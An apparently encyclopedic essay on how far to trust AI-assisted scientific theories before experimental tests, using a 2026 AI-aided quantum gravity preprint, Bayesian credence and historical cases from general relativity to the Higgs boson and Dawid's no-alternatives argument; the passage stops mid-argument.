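# Trusting AI-generated scientific theories before experimental confirmation

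## What it means to trust a theory before it is tested

A scientific theory is a set of claims about how some part of the world works, from which people can derive predictions. People normally come to believe a theory through experimental confirmation, which means support from measurements or observations that could have contradicted it. Observations through a telescope count as much as laboratory results. Testing comes after a theory is proposed, sometimes decades later, and until then people still have to decide whether to work on the theory, fund it, teach it or build on it. AI systems now help produce theories that have not yet been tested.

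A recent case comes from quantum gravity. Einstein's general relativity treats gravity as the curvature of space and time, while quantum mechanics governs matter and energy on very small scales, and physicists have no agreed theory that joins the two. In *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, Chandrasekaran (2026) proposed one for empty space, with help from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Chandrasekaran is a physicist at Stanford who also works for OpenAI. The work took months and about 400 million tokens (the fragments of text that such models process), according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026). He builds a quantum description on null cones, the surfaces along which light travels to or from a point. For the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons (the hypothetical quanta of gravity), he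 obtains a finite answer where the usual approximation gives infinity. He also recovers the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole and, at low energies, Einstein's equations with a first quantum correction.

In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, Oppenheim (2026) found that the preprint's main claims were not established. Oppenheim works on a rival approach, but his objections are specific. For instance, he says Chandrasekaran assumes the central symmetry of general relativity as an axiom instead of showing that a theory with that symmetry exists. Even if a later version fixed every such gap, no experiment could yet tell whether nature follows the theory. A journal referee, a funding agency and a student looking for a thesis topic would each still have to decide what to do about it.

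### Five kinds of output

Press reports call many different AI products discoveries. It helps to sort them by what remains in doubt once the system has finished.

A theorem leaves the least to take on trust, and no experiment could count for or against it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He made it with Claude, Anthropic's model. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof after running several independent checking programs, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Understanding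 AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out that the proof could be wrong only if all of those programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. In Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that a proof that satisfies the computer will very probably satisfy him, but that he does not understand this one yet.

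A derivation within an accepted theory works out something new from physics that experiments already support. The blog post *AI and Chiral Fermions*, on the website of Columbia University's mathematics department, describes an example by the particle theorist Nathaniel Craig, a visitor at OpenAI. Physicists make the Standard Model, their theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity, mathematically well defined by replacing continuous spacetime with a grid. For fifty years this has worked for electromagnetism and the strong nuclear force but not for the electroweak interactions, which treat left-handed and right-handed particles differently. Craig extends a construction that Martin Lüscher worked out in 1998 for a simpler case, and GPT-6 Astra led the proof. Any error would lie in the 123 pages of reasoning and would not cast doubt on the Standard Model itself. Models have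 also become good at smaller problems of this kind. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that Astra solved nearly 90% of a set of unpublished problems that each take a leading physicist about a day, collected by Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru.

Doubt about a trained model's prediction can be expressed as an error rate. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and its public database holds more than 200 million such predictions. *AI Is Changing Science* (Mihai, 2026) recounts that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, told a panel in the summer of 2026 that trust in such a model begins with ordinary testing. He said people need to know what went into the training data, what the developers held back, and whether the test cases resembled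 the way scientists would really use the system. He also wanted tests on data that appear after training. Doubting a single AlphaFold structure then means asking whether that protein is like the ones on which the model did well.

A hypothesis about a mechanism goes further, because it names a cause. AlphaFold predicts the final shape of a protein but doesn't explain how a chain of amino acids in water folds into it. Mizrahi makes this point in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, drawing on a group of protein scientists. If a language model proposed that, in one protein, a particular helix forms first and the rest of the chain collapses around it, the final shape could not show whether the proposal was right, since several folding routes may lead to the same shape. Someone would have to intervene, for example by altering the helix and checking whether the protein still folds.

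A new fundamental theory such as Chandrasekaran's leaves the most to doubt. The mathematics may contain a mistake, and even flawless mathematics may not describe our universe. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) makes this second problem its central point, noting that string theory and loop quantum gravity are already sophisticated candidates and that no experimental evidence singles out either one. The preprint's own checks do not provide experimental evidence either. Its black-hole entropy agrees with other theorists' calculations, but nobody has ever measured the entropy of a black hole.

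Real outputs mix these kinds. Chandrasekaran's preprint contains dozens of derivations, which a reader can check line by line, but it also contains a claim about nature, which that checking cannot confirm. Confidence in the derivations therefore does not automatically extend to the claim.

### Pursuit, credence and acceptance

The word "trust" covers several attitudes, and much disagreement about AI-generated theories comes from people who mean different ones.

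Scientists can pursue a theory, meaning work on it because it is worth the effort, without believing it. The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished pursuit from acceptance in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He observed that scientists often work on a young theory while still accepting an older one, and argued that this is reasonable when the young theory is solving problems faster than its rivals. For example, a theory of quantum gravity with a 2% chance of being right might well be worth a year of work.

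To accept a theory is to treat it as settled enough to build on. The best-known account of acceptance comes from constructive empiricism, a position Bas van Fraassen set out in 1980. As *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing oneself to using it. It does not require believing that the theory's unobservable parts are real. Engineers who launch rockets with Newton's laws are in roughly this position. They rely on the laws completely within a domain, and know that relativity has superseded them outside it.

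Müller and colleagues, who want to describe the behaviour of a fixed neural network, use "empirically adequate" to mean only that a theory agrees with the observations available so far. This standard is far too weak for an untested theory, because a person or a machine can meet it simply by building a theory to fit the known data. In van Fraassen's stronger sense, an empirically adequate theory agrees with all observations in its domain, including those that nobody has made yet. If no experiment can test a theory, it is hard to say what would justify believing that it is adequate in this stronger sense.

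Credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. It changes with evidence according to a rule that goes back to Thomas Bayes in the eighteenth century, and that is easiest to use in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the theory is true than if it is false. A reader who gives a new theory a 10% chance of being true puts the odds at 1 to 9. Suppose the theory then passes a check that 60% of true theories of its kind would pass and 20% of false ones would. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 9 and the reader's credence rises to 25%. Two more checks of the same strength would raise it to 75%, provided each can fail independently of the others. If a single shared error could explain all three passes, the reader should stay much closer to 25%. Going from 10% to 95% requires a combined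 likelihood ratio of 171.

The starting credence matters as much as the evidence. If only one theory in a thousand of its kind is right, the check with a ratio of 3 raises credence from 0.1% to about 0.3%. Something like this reasoning lies behind the harsher reactions to Chandrasekaran's preprint. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit said that he had looked through thousands of papers with similar claims about quantum gravity and that none had been confirmed. His remark deserves weight as a warning about the base rate (the share of theories of a given kind that turn out to be right). But it doesn't measure that rate, because a correct theory would also have gone unconfirmed in a field where experiments cannot yet distinguish between theories.

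A person can pursue a theory without having much credence in it or accepting it. They might spend years working on the theory, give it a one in twenty chance of being true, and oppose building a reactor that relies on it. How much credence acceptance requires depends on how the theory will be used.

### Discovery and justification

How someone came up with a theory is a separate question from why anyone should believe it. Philosophers usually credit Hans Reichenbach (1938) and Karl Popper with the distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they test and defend them. The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him after he dreamt of a snake eating its own tail. The dream is not evidence for or against the ring structure.

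Mizrahi applies the distinction to AI. Most AI systems in science are black boxes, meaning nobody can follow how they get from input to output. He argues that an opaque process is harmless as a source of ideas, since human inspiration is opaque too. But justification has to be open to the scientific community, so scientists should not use black-box systems for it until someone can explain them. Scientists must never accept "the computer said so" as a reason, or they will end up shifting responsibility for their mistakes onto a machine, which the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls agency laundering.

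The Riemann proof fits this rule well. Nobody needs to know how Claude found the argument, because the programs that check it are open to inspection and don't rely on Claude's authority. AlphaFold fits the rule less well. A crystallographer can compare a predicted structure with a measured one without knowing anything about neural networks, so one of Mizrahi's statements, that nobody can test or confirm a black box's outputs without knowing how it works, is too strong if read literally. Once enough such comparisons exist, the fact that a structure came from AlphaFold becomes Bayesian evidence for it, because AlphaFold's structures have mostly turned out right.

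Mizrahi partly allows for this. He holds that coming from an opaque system gives an idea no justification, but he also grants that when an idea's origin does bear on its truth, the origin should be assessed as part of the justification. The second claim is better. Kekulé's dream is not evidence for his idea because dreams have no record of getting chemistry right, but whether a given AI system has such a record is a factual question. For fundamental theories we mostly lack the answer, because a record requires test results.

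### Why the test may be missing

Some theories can't be tested yet because the necessary instruments don't exist. Physicists expect quantum effects of gravity to become strong at energies about a million billion times higher than the Large Hadron Collider reaches, and nobody knows how to build a machine that could reach them. Other tests are limited by money, as when a theory in particle physics needs a new collider costing billions. Testing a claim that some treatment in middle age prevents dementia takes decades of follow-up, whatever the budget. Ethics also limits testing in medicine, since nobody may give people a suspected poison to confirm a theory about it. Randomised trials are the gold standard in medicine, but researchers often have to rely on observational studies and pooled analyses of existing data, as *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito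 and colleagues, 2025) describes.

These obstacles matter only if a theory makes a prediction to test. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer, whom Rzeczpospolita also quotes, objected that Chandrasekaran's preprint contains no testable hypotheses. RBC-Ukraine's *400 млн токенів GPT-6* says more mildly that researchers still have to find out whether the approach predicts anything measurable that would distinguish it from other theories, and that so far it covers only a vacuum, without matter. If a theory makes no such prediction, a better instrument would not help until someone had derived a value to measure.

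A feasible test may also never happen because too many others are waiting. Cornelio and colleagues describe a bottleneck in which AI systems generate hypotheses quickly but experts still check them slowly by hand. A laboratory that can test fifty hypotheses a year and receives five thousand will leave 99% of them untested, good and bad alike. The chemist Omar Yaghi, whom Mihai heard at the same meeting as Jumper, spoke of a move from scarcity to abundance, in which the hard part of his work is now choosing which new material to make rather than making it.

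### When the author is a machine

These problems existed before AI, but they arise under different conditions when the author is a machine. The most visible change is volume. According to Rzeczpospolita, the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri said that the amount of material in Chandrasekaran's preprint would once have taken years to produce and now takes perhaps a few months. Another change is that the people who use a result may be unable to follow the process that produced it.

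Because AI models are trained on the existing literature, it is hard to tell whether a model has derived a result or recalled it. This is why Raju had to ask colleagues for problems that had never appeared online. Likewise, when an AI-generated theory agrees with a known result, that result may have been in the model's training data.

Finally, a language model has no reputation to lose. A physicist who signs a bad theory loses standing with colleagues, which gives readers some reason to assume that the author checked the work before publishing. Chandrasekaran signed his preprint alone, so his reputation is still at risk if the result is wrong.

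## Theories that waited for confirmation, from general relativity to the Higgs boson

People who defend an untested theory often point out that some of the most successful theories in physics also had to wait for confirmation. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and nobody detected one directly until 2015. The Higgs boson was found 48 years after it was predicted. These cases show that a theory can be right long before anyone can test it. Whether they are any reason to believe another untested theory depends on how much evidence physicists already had before confirmation, and on what happened to the other theories that were untested at the time.

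### General relativity up to 1960

When Einstein finished general relativity in November 1915, one piece of evidence already supported it. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, shifts slightly around the Sun with every orbit. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier announced that the pull of the other planets did not account for all of this motion. The unexplained part is about 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), and general relativity gives 43 arcseconds. The theory's only adjustable constant is the strength of gravity, which laboratories measure separately, as Will (2014) notes in *Was Einstein Right?*, so Einstein could not have tuned the theory to fit. But he knew the figure in advance, so this was accommodation (agreement with a result that the theory's author already had) rather than novel prediction.

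The theory also predicted how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight. In 1911, before completing the theory, Einstein had calculated that a ray grazing the Sun should bend by about 0.87 arcseconds. Treating light as particles that fall under Newton's law gives the same answer, as Johann Georg von Soldner had pointed out in 1801, according to *Experimental Tests of General Relativity* (2008). The 1915 theory doubled the figure to 1.75 arcseconds because it accounts for the curvature of space near the Sun. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* mentions that earlier attempts to measure the bending had failed because of war and weather. This was lucky for Einstein, since a good measurement in 1914 would have contradicted the value he had published.

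British astronomers measured the bending during the solar eclipse of May 1919, from Sobral in Brazil and from the island of Principe off West Africa. According to *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007), a history of the expeditions, Arthur Eddington, who led the Principe team, was one of the few astronomers who believed Einstein's theory. Frank Dyson, who organised both expeditions, was sceptical, and later wrote that the result was "contrary to my expectations". One telescope at Sobral gave 1.98 arcseconds and the one on Principe gave 1.61. A second telescope at Sobral gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian figure, but it had lost focus during the eclipse and the astronomers set its result aside.

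Critics have since accused Eddington of discarding the plates that didn't suit him, but the surviving worksheets and letters show that Dyson's staff at Greenwich analysed the Sobral plates without him and that Dyson decided to discard the bad ones. Dyson also had a technical reason. As *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019) explains, his team's analysis showed that the bad plates agreed with Newton only if the telescope's magnification had changed a great deal as well as its focus. When Dyson's draft averaged the results from the two Sobral telescopes and got 1.83 arcseconds, Eddington objected that it was arbitrary to mix in a result that disagreed in order to get a mean so near the expected value.

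The eclipse measurement made Einstein famous, but it was rough. Will puts its accuracy at 30%, and later eclipses gave results from half to twice the predicted value. Astronomers did not show definitively that the bending had the full predicted value until the late 1960s. A careful reader in 1920 could have concluded that gravity bends light and that Einstein's figure fitted better than Newton's, but this was far from establishing the whole theory.

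General relativity also implies that light loses energy as it climbs away from a massive body, which shifts it towards the red end of the spectrum. For years the evidence seemed to go against this prediction. In December 1918 Eddington wrote to the mathematician Hermann Weyl that two leading observers of the Sun, Charles St. John and John Evershed, seemed sure that the effect was absent, and called this "rather a severe blow". *Not Only Because of Theory* recounts that St. John reversed his conclusion after the success of the eclipse expeditions. Since the eclipse results had prompted the change, it added little independent support for the theory.

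The next claim was worse, because both the prediction and the measurement were wrong. In 1925 the American astronomer Walter Adams reported that the redshift of Sirius B, a small and very dense star, matched Eddington's prediction of about 20 kilometres per second. The modern value is about 80. Adams knew what number to expect, and his spectrum included light from the much brighter star next to Sirius B. *Testing General Relativity* (2015) still gives his result as the first recognition of the effect.

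Robert Pound and Glen Rebka confirmed gravitational redshift in 1960 by sending gamma rays up and down a 22.5-metre tower at Harvard. General relativity predicts a change in frequency of 2.45 parts in a thousand trillion over that height. Their measurement agreed with the prediction to within 10%, and Pound and Joseph Snider later reached 1%. Einstein had regarded the redshift as a crucial test of his theory, but Will explains that every theory that treats gravity as curved spacetime in the same general way predicts the same redshift, so the successful test did not rule out general relativity's closest rivals.

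Forty-five years after its publication, general relativity rested on one number for Mercury, some poor measurements of starlight, and a redshift that its rivals also predicted. *Underdetermination in Classic and Modern Tests of General Relativity* (2023) describes these three tests as the theory's only firm empirical basis for nearly half a century. Will calls the years from 1920 to 1960 a hibernation, when physicists paid the subject little attention. Nobody had tested its predictions about gravitational waves or the effects of a rotating mass. In 1961 Carl Brans and Robert Dicke published a rival theory with an adjustable constant that could bring its predictions as close to Einstein's as anyone liked. Better measurements then ruled out more and more versions of such theories. Radio astronomers had measured the bending of light to about 1% by 1975, and in 2002 radio signals from the Cassini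 spacecraft agreed with general relativity to a few parts in 100,000.

### Gravitational waves and a wrong derivation

In 1916 Einstein proposed that moving masses send out waves in the curvature of spacetime. In 1918 he corrected mistakes in that paper and calculated how much energy the waves carry away, though Eddington later found that the new formula was off by a factor of two. Einstein had obtained these results from a simplified version of his equations. Twenty years after the first paper, he tried to find an exact solution to the full equations and concluded that the waves do not exist.

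Kennefick's *Controversies in the History of the Radiation Reaction problem in General Relativity* describes how Einstein and his assistant Nathan Rosen concluded in 1936 that gravitational waves do not exist. They had looked for an exact solution that described a flat wavefront, and found that some of the quantities in it always became infinite somewhere. They sent a paper to the *Physical Review*, and the editor returned it with a critical report from an anonymous referee, who pointed out that the difficulty disappeared if the same solution was described as a cylindrical wave. The infinities then lay along the central axis, where there could be matter producing the wave. Einstein replied that he had not authorised the editor to show the paper to specialists, called the comments erroneous, and withdrew the paper.

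Leopold Infeld, Einstein's next assistant, doubted the result at first, but he accepted Einstein's argument and became more confident after constructing his own proof. Howard Robertson, a relativist at Princeton, went through Infeld's proof with him, and they found the error. Einstein quickly agreed and rewrote the paper. The revised version, which included gravitational waves, appeared in another journal in 1937. *A Brief History of Gravitational Waves* (2016) identifies Robertson as the anonymous referee and adds that Rosen continued to believe the waves were a mathematical construct with no physical meaning.

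Einstein derived a false consequence from a correct theory that he knew better than anyone. Infeld's proof was a poor check because he had already come to believe the conclusion. The confusion also outlasted Einstein's correction. In 1946 Ning Hu presented a calculation showing that two orbiting stars should lose energy by emitting waves. Before publication he found a mistake, and correcting it reversed the sign, so that the stars gained energy instead. In 1951 Infeld and Adrian Scheidegger calculated that the waves had no effect on the orbit. By the early 1950s, competent physicists had therefore derived three incompatible predictions from general relativity for two orbiting stars.

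A test became possible in 1974, when Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pulsar, a neutron star that sends out regular radio pulses, in orbit around another dense star. Gravity in this system is so strong that the point in the orbit where the stars come closest shifts by 4.22 degrees a year, as *Pulsars and Gravity* (2015) reports, compared with Mercury's 43 arcseconds a century. If the two stars are losing energy to gravitational waves, each orbit should take slightly less time than the one before. According to *Relativistic Binary Pulsar B1913+16*, the predicted change is 2.402 trillionths of a second per second, or about 76 millionths of a second a year. Taylor's group measured the effect within about four years. *Relativistic Measurements from Timing the Binary Pulsar PSR B1913+16* (2016) reports, from three decades of data, that the observed change is 0.9983 ± 0.0016 times the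 predicted one. Theorists were still arguing in the late 1970s about whether Einstein's energy formula followed from his theory for such a system, so the agreement also supported the derivation.

After that, most physicists treated general relativity as settled, and this affected how they interpreted later results. The theory predicts that a rotating mass drags the space around it, so the Gravity Probe B satellite carried gyroscopes around the Earth in 2004 and 2005 to look for a drift of 38 thousandths of an arcsecond a year. Patches of electric charge disturbed the gyroscopes, and the team needed until 2010 to remove the disturbance from the data. The measurements confirmed the dragging to 20%, and a much larger drift, caused by the curvature of space around the Earth, to 0.3%. If they had disagreed with the theory, most physicists would probably have blamed the gyroscopes.

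In September 2015 the LIGO detectors in the United States directly observed a gravitational wave for the first time, from two merging black holes. The observation started a new kind of astronomy, but the existence of the waves probably surprised few physicists.

### The neutrino and the Higgs boson

The neutrino was also an unseen object proposed to preserve a trusted law, in this case the conservation of energy. In beta decay, an atomic nucleus loses a fixed amount of energy and emits an electron, but the electrons' energies vary and usually fall short of that amount. Niels Bohr was willing to consider that energy is not conserved in such processes. In December 1930, Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that a second particle, too elusive to detect, carries off the rest. Enrico Fermi included this particle in his 1934 theory of beta decay, which accounted well for the distribution of the electrons'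 energies. Physicists therefore had indirect evidence for the neutrino long before anyone detected one.

In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls estimated that a neutrino could cross about a thousand light years of solid matter, and concluded that there was no practical way to observe one. They could not have foreseen the nuclear reactor, which emits neutrinos in enormous numbers. In 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines placed a detector beside a reactor in South Carolina and recorded a few neutrinos an hour.

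Physicists predicted the Higgs boson while solving a problem about mass. The theory that joins electromagnetism with the weak nuclear force depends on a symmetry that seems to require the W and Z, the particles that carry the weak force, to have no mass. But experiments implied that they are heavy. In 1964 Peter Higgs, François Englert and several others showed how a field that fills all of space could give these particles mass without spoiling the symmetry. Their solution required one new particle, the Higgs boson. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the W and Z in 1983 with about the masses the theory predicted, but nobody had yet found the Higgs boson.

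Mättig and Stöltzner (2018) explain in *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* that the theory did not fix the Higgs boson's mass and gave only an upper limit of 800 GeV (a proton weighs about 1 GeV), above which the theory became inconsistent. By 2011 direct searches had ruled out anything up to 114 GeV, and precise measurements of other particles suggested a value below 157 GeV. CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) could search the whole range in between. In July 2012 the teams at its two main experiments both announced a new particle at about 125 GeV.

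The philosopher Richard Dawid has used the Higgs boson as an example of well-founded trust before confirmation. But when Mättig and Stöltzner asked physicists in the autumn of 2011, months before the discovery, how likely the LHC was to find the Standard Model Higgs boson, the answers were spread almost evenly from 0 to 100%. About 35% of respondents gave it a chance of 40% or less, and only 22% of theorists and 15% of experimentalists gave it more than 80%. Only a tenth of the 15,000 physicists contacted replied, and some of the doubters expected a more complicated kind of Higgs boson rather than none. Even so, physicists were far from a consensus on a well-motivated prediction that was 47 years old and belonged to a very successful theory.

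### Theories that failed

In 1846, Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off its predicted path. Johann Galle in Berlin pointed a telescope there and, on the first night, found Neptune within a degree of the predicted place. The discovery made Le Verrier famous. So when he announced in 1859 that Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, he proposed that an unseen planet, or a group of small bodies, circled closer to the Sun. A country doctor reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun's face, and Le Verrier computed an orbit for the supposed planet, which was named Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it does not exist, and general relativity explains Mercury's motion without it.

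Le Verrier used the same reasoning to predict Neptune and Vulcan. Each time, an orbit disagreed with Newton's law, and he kept the law and added an object. Pauli reasoned in the same way when he kept the conservation of energy and added the neutrino. In 1860 nobody could have distinguished the case for Vulcan from the case for Neptune by the quality of the argument, and Neptune was an excellent precedent because it involved the same law, method and astronomer.

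William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed in 1867 that atoms are rings and knots of swirling motion in the ether, the fluid that physicists then believed filled all space. Hermann von Helmholtz had proved that such vortices last forever in a fluid without friction, which would explain why atoms are permanent. Different knots would be different elements, and their vibrations would produce the colours of light that each element emits. British physicists worked on the idea for about twenty years. It never yielded a successful quantitative prediction about real atoms, and Kelvin gave it up around 1890 because he could not show that the vortices were stable. The physicist Albert Michelson was still tempted to say in 1903 that the idea "ought to be true even if it is not". Its most lasting result was in mathematics, where Kelvin's friend Peter Guthrie Tait began classifying knots systematically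 in order to list the possible atoms.

Unlike the vortex atom, minimal SU(5) made a prediction precise enough for an experiment to refute. Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow published the theory in 1974. It combines the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces into one, using the simplest mathematical symmetry that can do so, and it explains why the charges of the proton and the electron cancel exactly. It also implies that protons eventually decay, with an average lifetime of roughly 10³⁰ years, uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Physicists can test this without waiting that long, because a tank holding a few thousand tonnes of water contains more than 10³³ protons and neutrons, and some of them should decay every year. Physicists built such a tank in a salt mine in Ohio and reported in 1983 that they had seen no convincing decay of the expected kind. This result put the lifetime above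 about 6 × 10³¹ years and ruled out the simplest version of the theory.

Supersymmetry gives every known particle a heavier partner. In the survey by Mättig and Stöltzner, it was the most popular named explanation for any new physics that the LHC might find, with nearly a quarter of first choices. When respondents gave reasons for the theories they preferred, naturalness, elegance and simplicity each came well ahead of a better fit to the data. Theorists call a theory natural if it doesn't need finely tuned corrections, and many believed in supersymmetry because it could remove the need for such tuning in the Higgs mass. In the Standard Model, quantum effects change the square of that mass enormously, and unless something cancels them, the theory needs a correction tuned to dozens of decimal places. Supersymmetric partners would cancel these effects if they weighed around 1,000 GeV, which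 is within the LHC's reach, but the LHC did not find the partners.

Supersymmetry did pass one test, but the result was only modest evidence for it. Its simplest version requires a Higgs boson lighter than about 130 GeV, and the measured mass is 125 GeV. But experiments had already narrowed the mass to between 114 and 157 GeV. If every mass in that range is equally likely under the Standard Model, the chance of a mass below 130 GeV is 16 in 43, while supersymmetry guarantees it. The likelihood ratio is about 2.7, which would raise a credence in supersymmetry from 20% to 40%. Supersymmetry is also much harder to refute than minimal SU(5), because theorists can make the partner particles heavier and accept some loss of naturalness.

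### What the precedents license

Each confirmed prediction came out of physics that had already passed serious tests, and giving up the prediction would have meant giving up some of that physics. General relativity, which had a good deal of support by 1974, would have been wrong if gravitational waves did not exist. Without the neutrino, physicists would have had to give up the conservation of energy. Without the Higgs boson, or something that played the same role, the theory that had predicted the W and Z bosons gave inconsistent answers at high energies. SU(5) and supersymmetry also started from tested physics, but they added new structure to it. The Standard Model describes existing experiments equally well without the proton decay that SU(5) predicted.

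This distinction is useful but limited. Newton's law had passed more tests by 1859 than general relativity had by 1960, and physicists could not reject Vulcan without giving up Newton's law, which they eventually had to do. A prediction that follows from a well-tested theory deserves considerably more credence than one that is merely compatible with it, but even a well-tested theory can fail at stronger gravity, higher energies or shorter distances than anyone has measured.

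These precedents justify patience and support pursuing an untested theory. If no instrument could have detected an effect, the failure to detect it is not evidence against the theory that predicts it, however many decades pass. Detecting neutrinos once seemed hopeless, but it became routine because of nuclear reactors, which people had built for other reasons.

Successes like general relativity and the Higgs boson are very weak evidence of how often untested theories turn out to be right, because they are a selected sample. Textbooks describe them at length because experiments confirmed them, and mention the abandoned theory of vortex atoms briefly or not at all. Suppose that one untested theory in ten is right, or one in a thousand. Given enough theories, either rate would produce a handful of famous successes, so their existence barely helps anyone decide between the two.

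Estimating a base rate requires a list of predictions compiled before the answer was known. *Higgs-mass predictions* (Schücker 2007, updated until 2011) lists 96 predictions for the mass of the Higgs boson, with central values from 109 GeV to 10¹⁸ GeV. Of these, 27 include the measured mass of 125 GeV, but some give ranges so wide that they were very likely to include it, such as 255 GeV plus or minus 145. Among the 61 predictions that allowed an error of 10 GeV or less, 13 were right, or about one in five. A random guess between 114 and 186 GeV, the range that a standard analysis favoured when Schücker began the list, would have had a slightly better chance of being within 10 GeV of the measured mass. The true success rate was even lower, because Schücker left out predictions that experiments had already excluded.

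Even the 13 winners did not all have the right theory. One pair of authors assumed that the Higgs boson is two top quarks bound together, another team that it comes from a fifth dimension, and several that supersymmetry is true. Mikhail Shaposhnikov and Christof Wetterich predicted 126.3 GeV, plus or minus 2.2, from an assumption about how gravity behaves at very high energies. Their success three years later is less impressive because the list also includes their second prediction, 150 GeV plus or minus 24, which they obtained by dropping one of their assumptions. If a wrong theory has about one chance in five of predicting the right number, a correct prediction has a likelihood ratio of at most 5 and would raise a theory's probability from 1% to a little under 5%.

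Another list concerns neutrinos, which come in three types and change from one to another as they travel. One of the quantities that govern these changes, an angle called θ13, was still unmeasured in 2006. *Differentiating Neutrino Models on the Basis of θ13 and Lepton Flavor Violation* (2008) describes a survey of 63 published models that predicted the angle, and says that only 5 to 10 of them were likely to survive a measurement. Several experiments then measured it, and *Models for Neutrino Masses and Mixings* (2013) reports that the results excluded a large fraction of the proposed models. Theorists promptly began to build new ones with the measured value as an input, so the large number of models that agree with experiment today doesn't show how well such models predict.

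Neither list gives a base rate for AI-generated theories. The people on them were mostly professional physicists working in a field with plenty of data, and many spent months on a model before publishing it. Their results still suggest that a reader should initially give a theory well below even odds if it adds new structure to known physics, and lower odds still if it makes no numerical prediction to check.

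Different precedents also apply to different kinds of AI output. Nathaniel Craig's construction within the Standard Model resembles Einstein's 1936 paper on gravitational waves, where the danger was a mistake that a good referee could find. Chandrasekaran's quantum gravity is a new claim about nature, so it is closer to minimal SU(5). It is less like general relativity in 1915, which accounted for Mercury's 43 arcseconds from the start, because the preprint explains no measurement that existing theories get wrong. Georgi and Glashow also gave experimenters a number to look for, which Chandrasekaran has not yet done.

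## Arguments for a theory that do not rest on data about it

String theorists have not given experimenters a definite number to look for either, but many are confident that their theory is right. It replaces point-like particles with tiny vibrating strings, and they hope it will describe gravity and all the other forces together. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, the philosopher Dawid (2017) notes that string theory has been a well-established approach for over three decades, although no experiment has confirmed it and nobody fully understands the theory. Dawid, who used the Higgs boson as an example of well-founded trust, thinks physicists can have good reasons to trust such a theory.

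Dawid calls this kind of support non-empirical confirmation. It comes from facts about the research process, such as how hard people have looked for a rival theory, and not from data that the theory predicts. (Ruiz de Olano, in *Confirmation, or Pursuit-Worthiness?*, explains that Dawid now prefers "meta-empirical".) Dawid counts anything that raises credence in a theory's viability as confirmation, however small the increase. A theory is viable if it is empirically adequate within some range, meaning that it agrees with all the data anyone could collect there, for example up to a certain energy.

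Dawid does not accept every reason physicists give for trusting a theory. Nobody has a clear way to measure elegance, and he sees no observation that links it to being right. He also doubts that a theory gains support by leading to new mathematics, since ideas far from physical reality can do the same. Kelvin's vortex theory of atoms, for example, was wrong but prompted Tait to classify knots.

The arguments he does accept are all meant to show that few other theories could fit what physicists already know. If thousands could, physicists would be very lucky to have found the right one.

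### No one has found an alternative

The no-alternatives argument applies when one theory solves a problem and scientists have searched long and hard for other solutions without finding any. If many solutions existed, someone would probably have found a second one by now, so there are probably few. The fewer there are, the better the chance that scientists already have the right one.

In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) turned this reasoning into a probabilistic model. They define an alternative as a theory that meets the same theoretical constraints and fits the same data as the original, but predicts a different result for some future experiment. A version with one parameter changed does not count, and neither does a reinterpretation that makes the same predictions. The model has four variables: the number of alternatives, whether the theory is empirically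 adequate, whether the search for alternatives has failed, and how difficult the problem is, which includes the limits of the scientists' abilities and tools.

The argument depends on four assumptions. The first two are that extra alternatives never make the search for them more likely to fail and never make the theory more likely to be adequate. The other two are assumptions of independence: once the number of alternatives is known, a failed search gives no further information about whether the theory is adequate, and the difficulty of the problem does not depend on the number of alternatives. Given these assumptions, a failed search always raises credence in the theory, provided the number of alternatives makes some difference to both the probability that the search fails and the probability that the theory is adequate.

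Suppose a reader sees a 20% chance that a theory has few alternatives and an 80% chance that it has many. With few alternatives the theory has an 80% chance of being adequate, and with many it has a 5% chance, so the reader's credence starts at 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 20%. A search would fail 90% of the time if few alternatives exist and 50% of the time if many do, which gives it an overall chance of failure of 58%. When the search does fail, the probability that few alternatives exist rises from 20% to 31%, and credence in the theory rises to about 28%. The increase is

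P(few) × P(many) × (0.8 − 0.05) × (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ P(search fails) = 0.083

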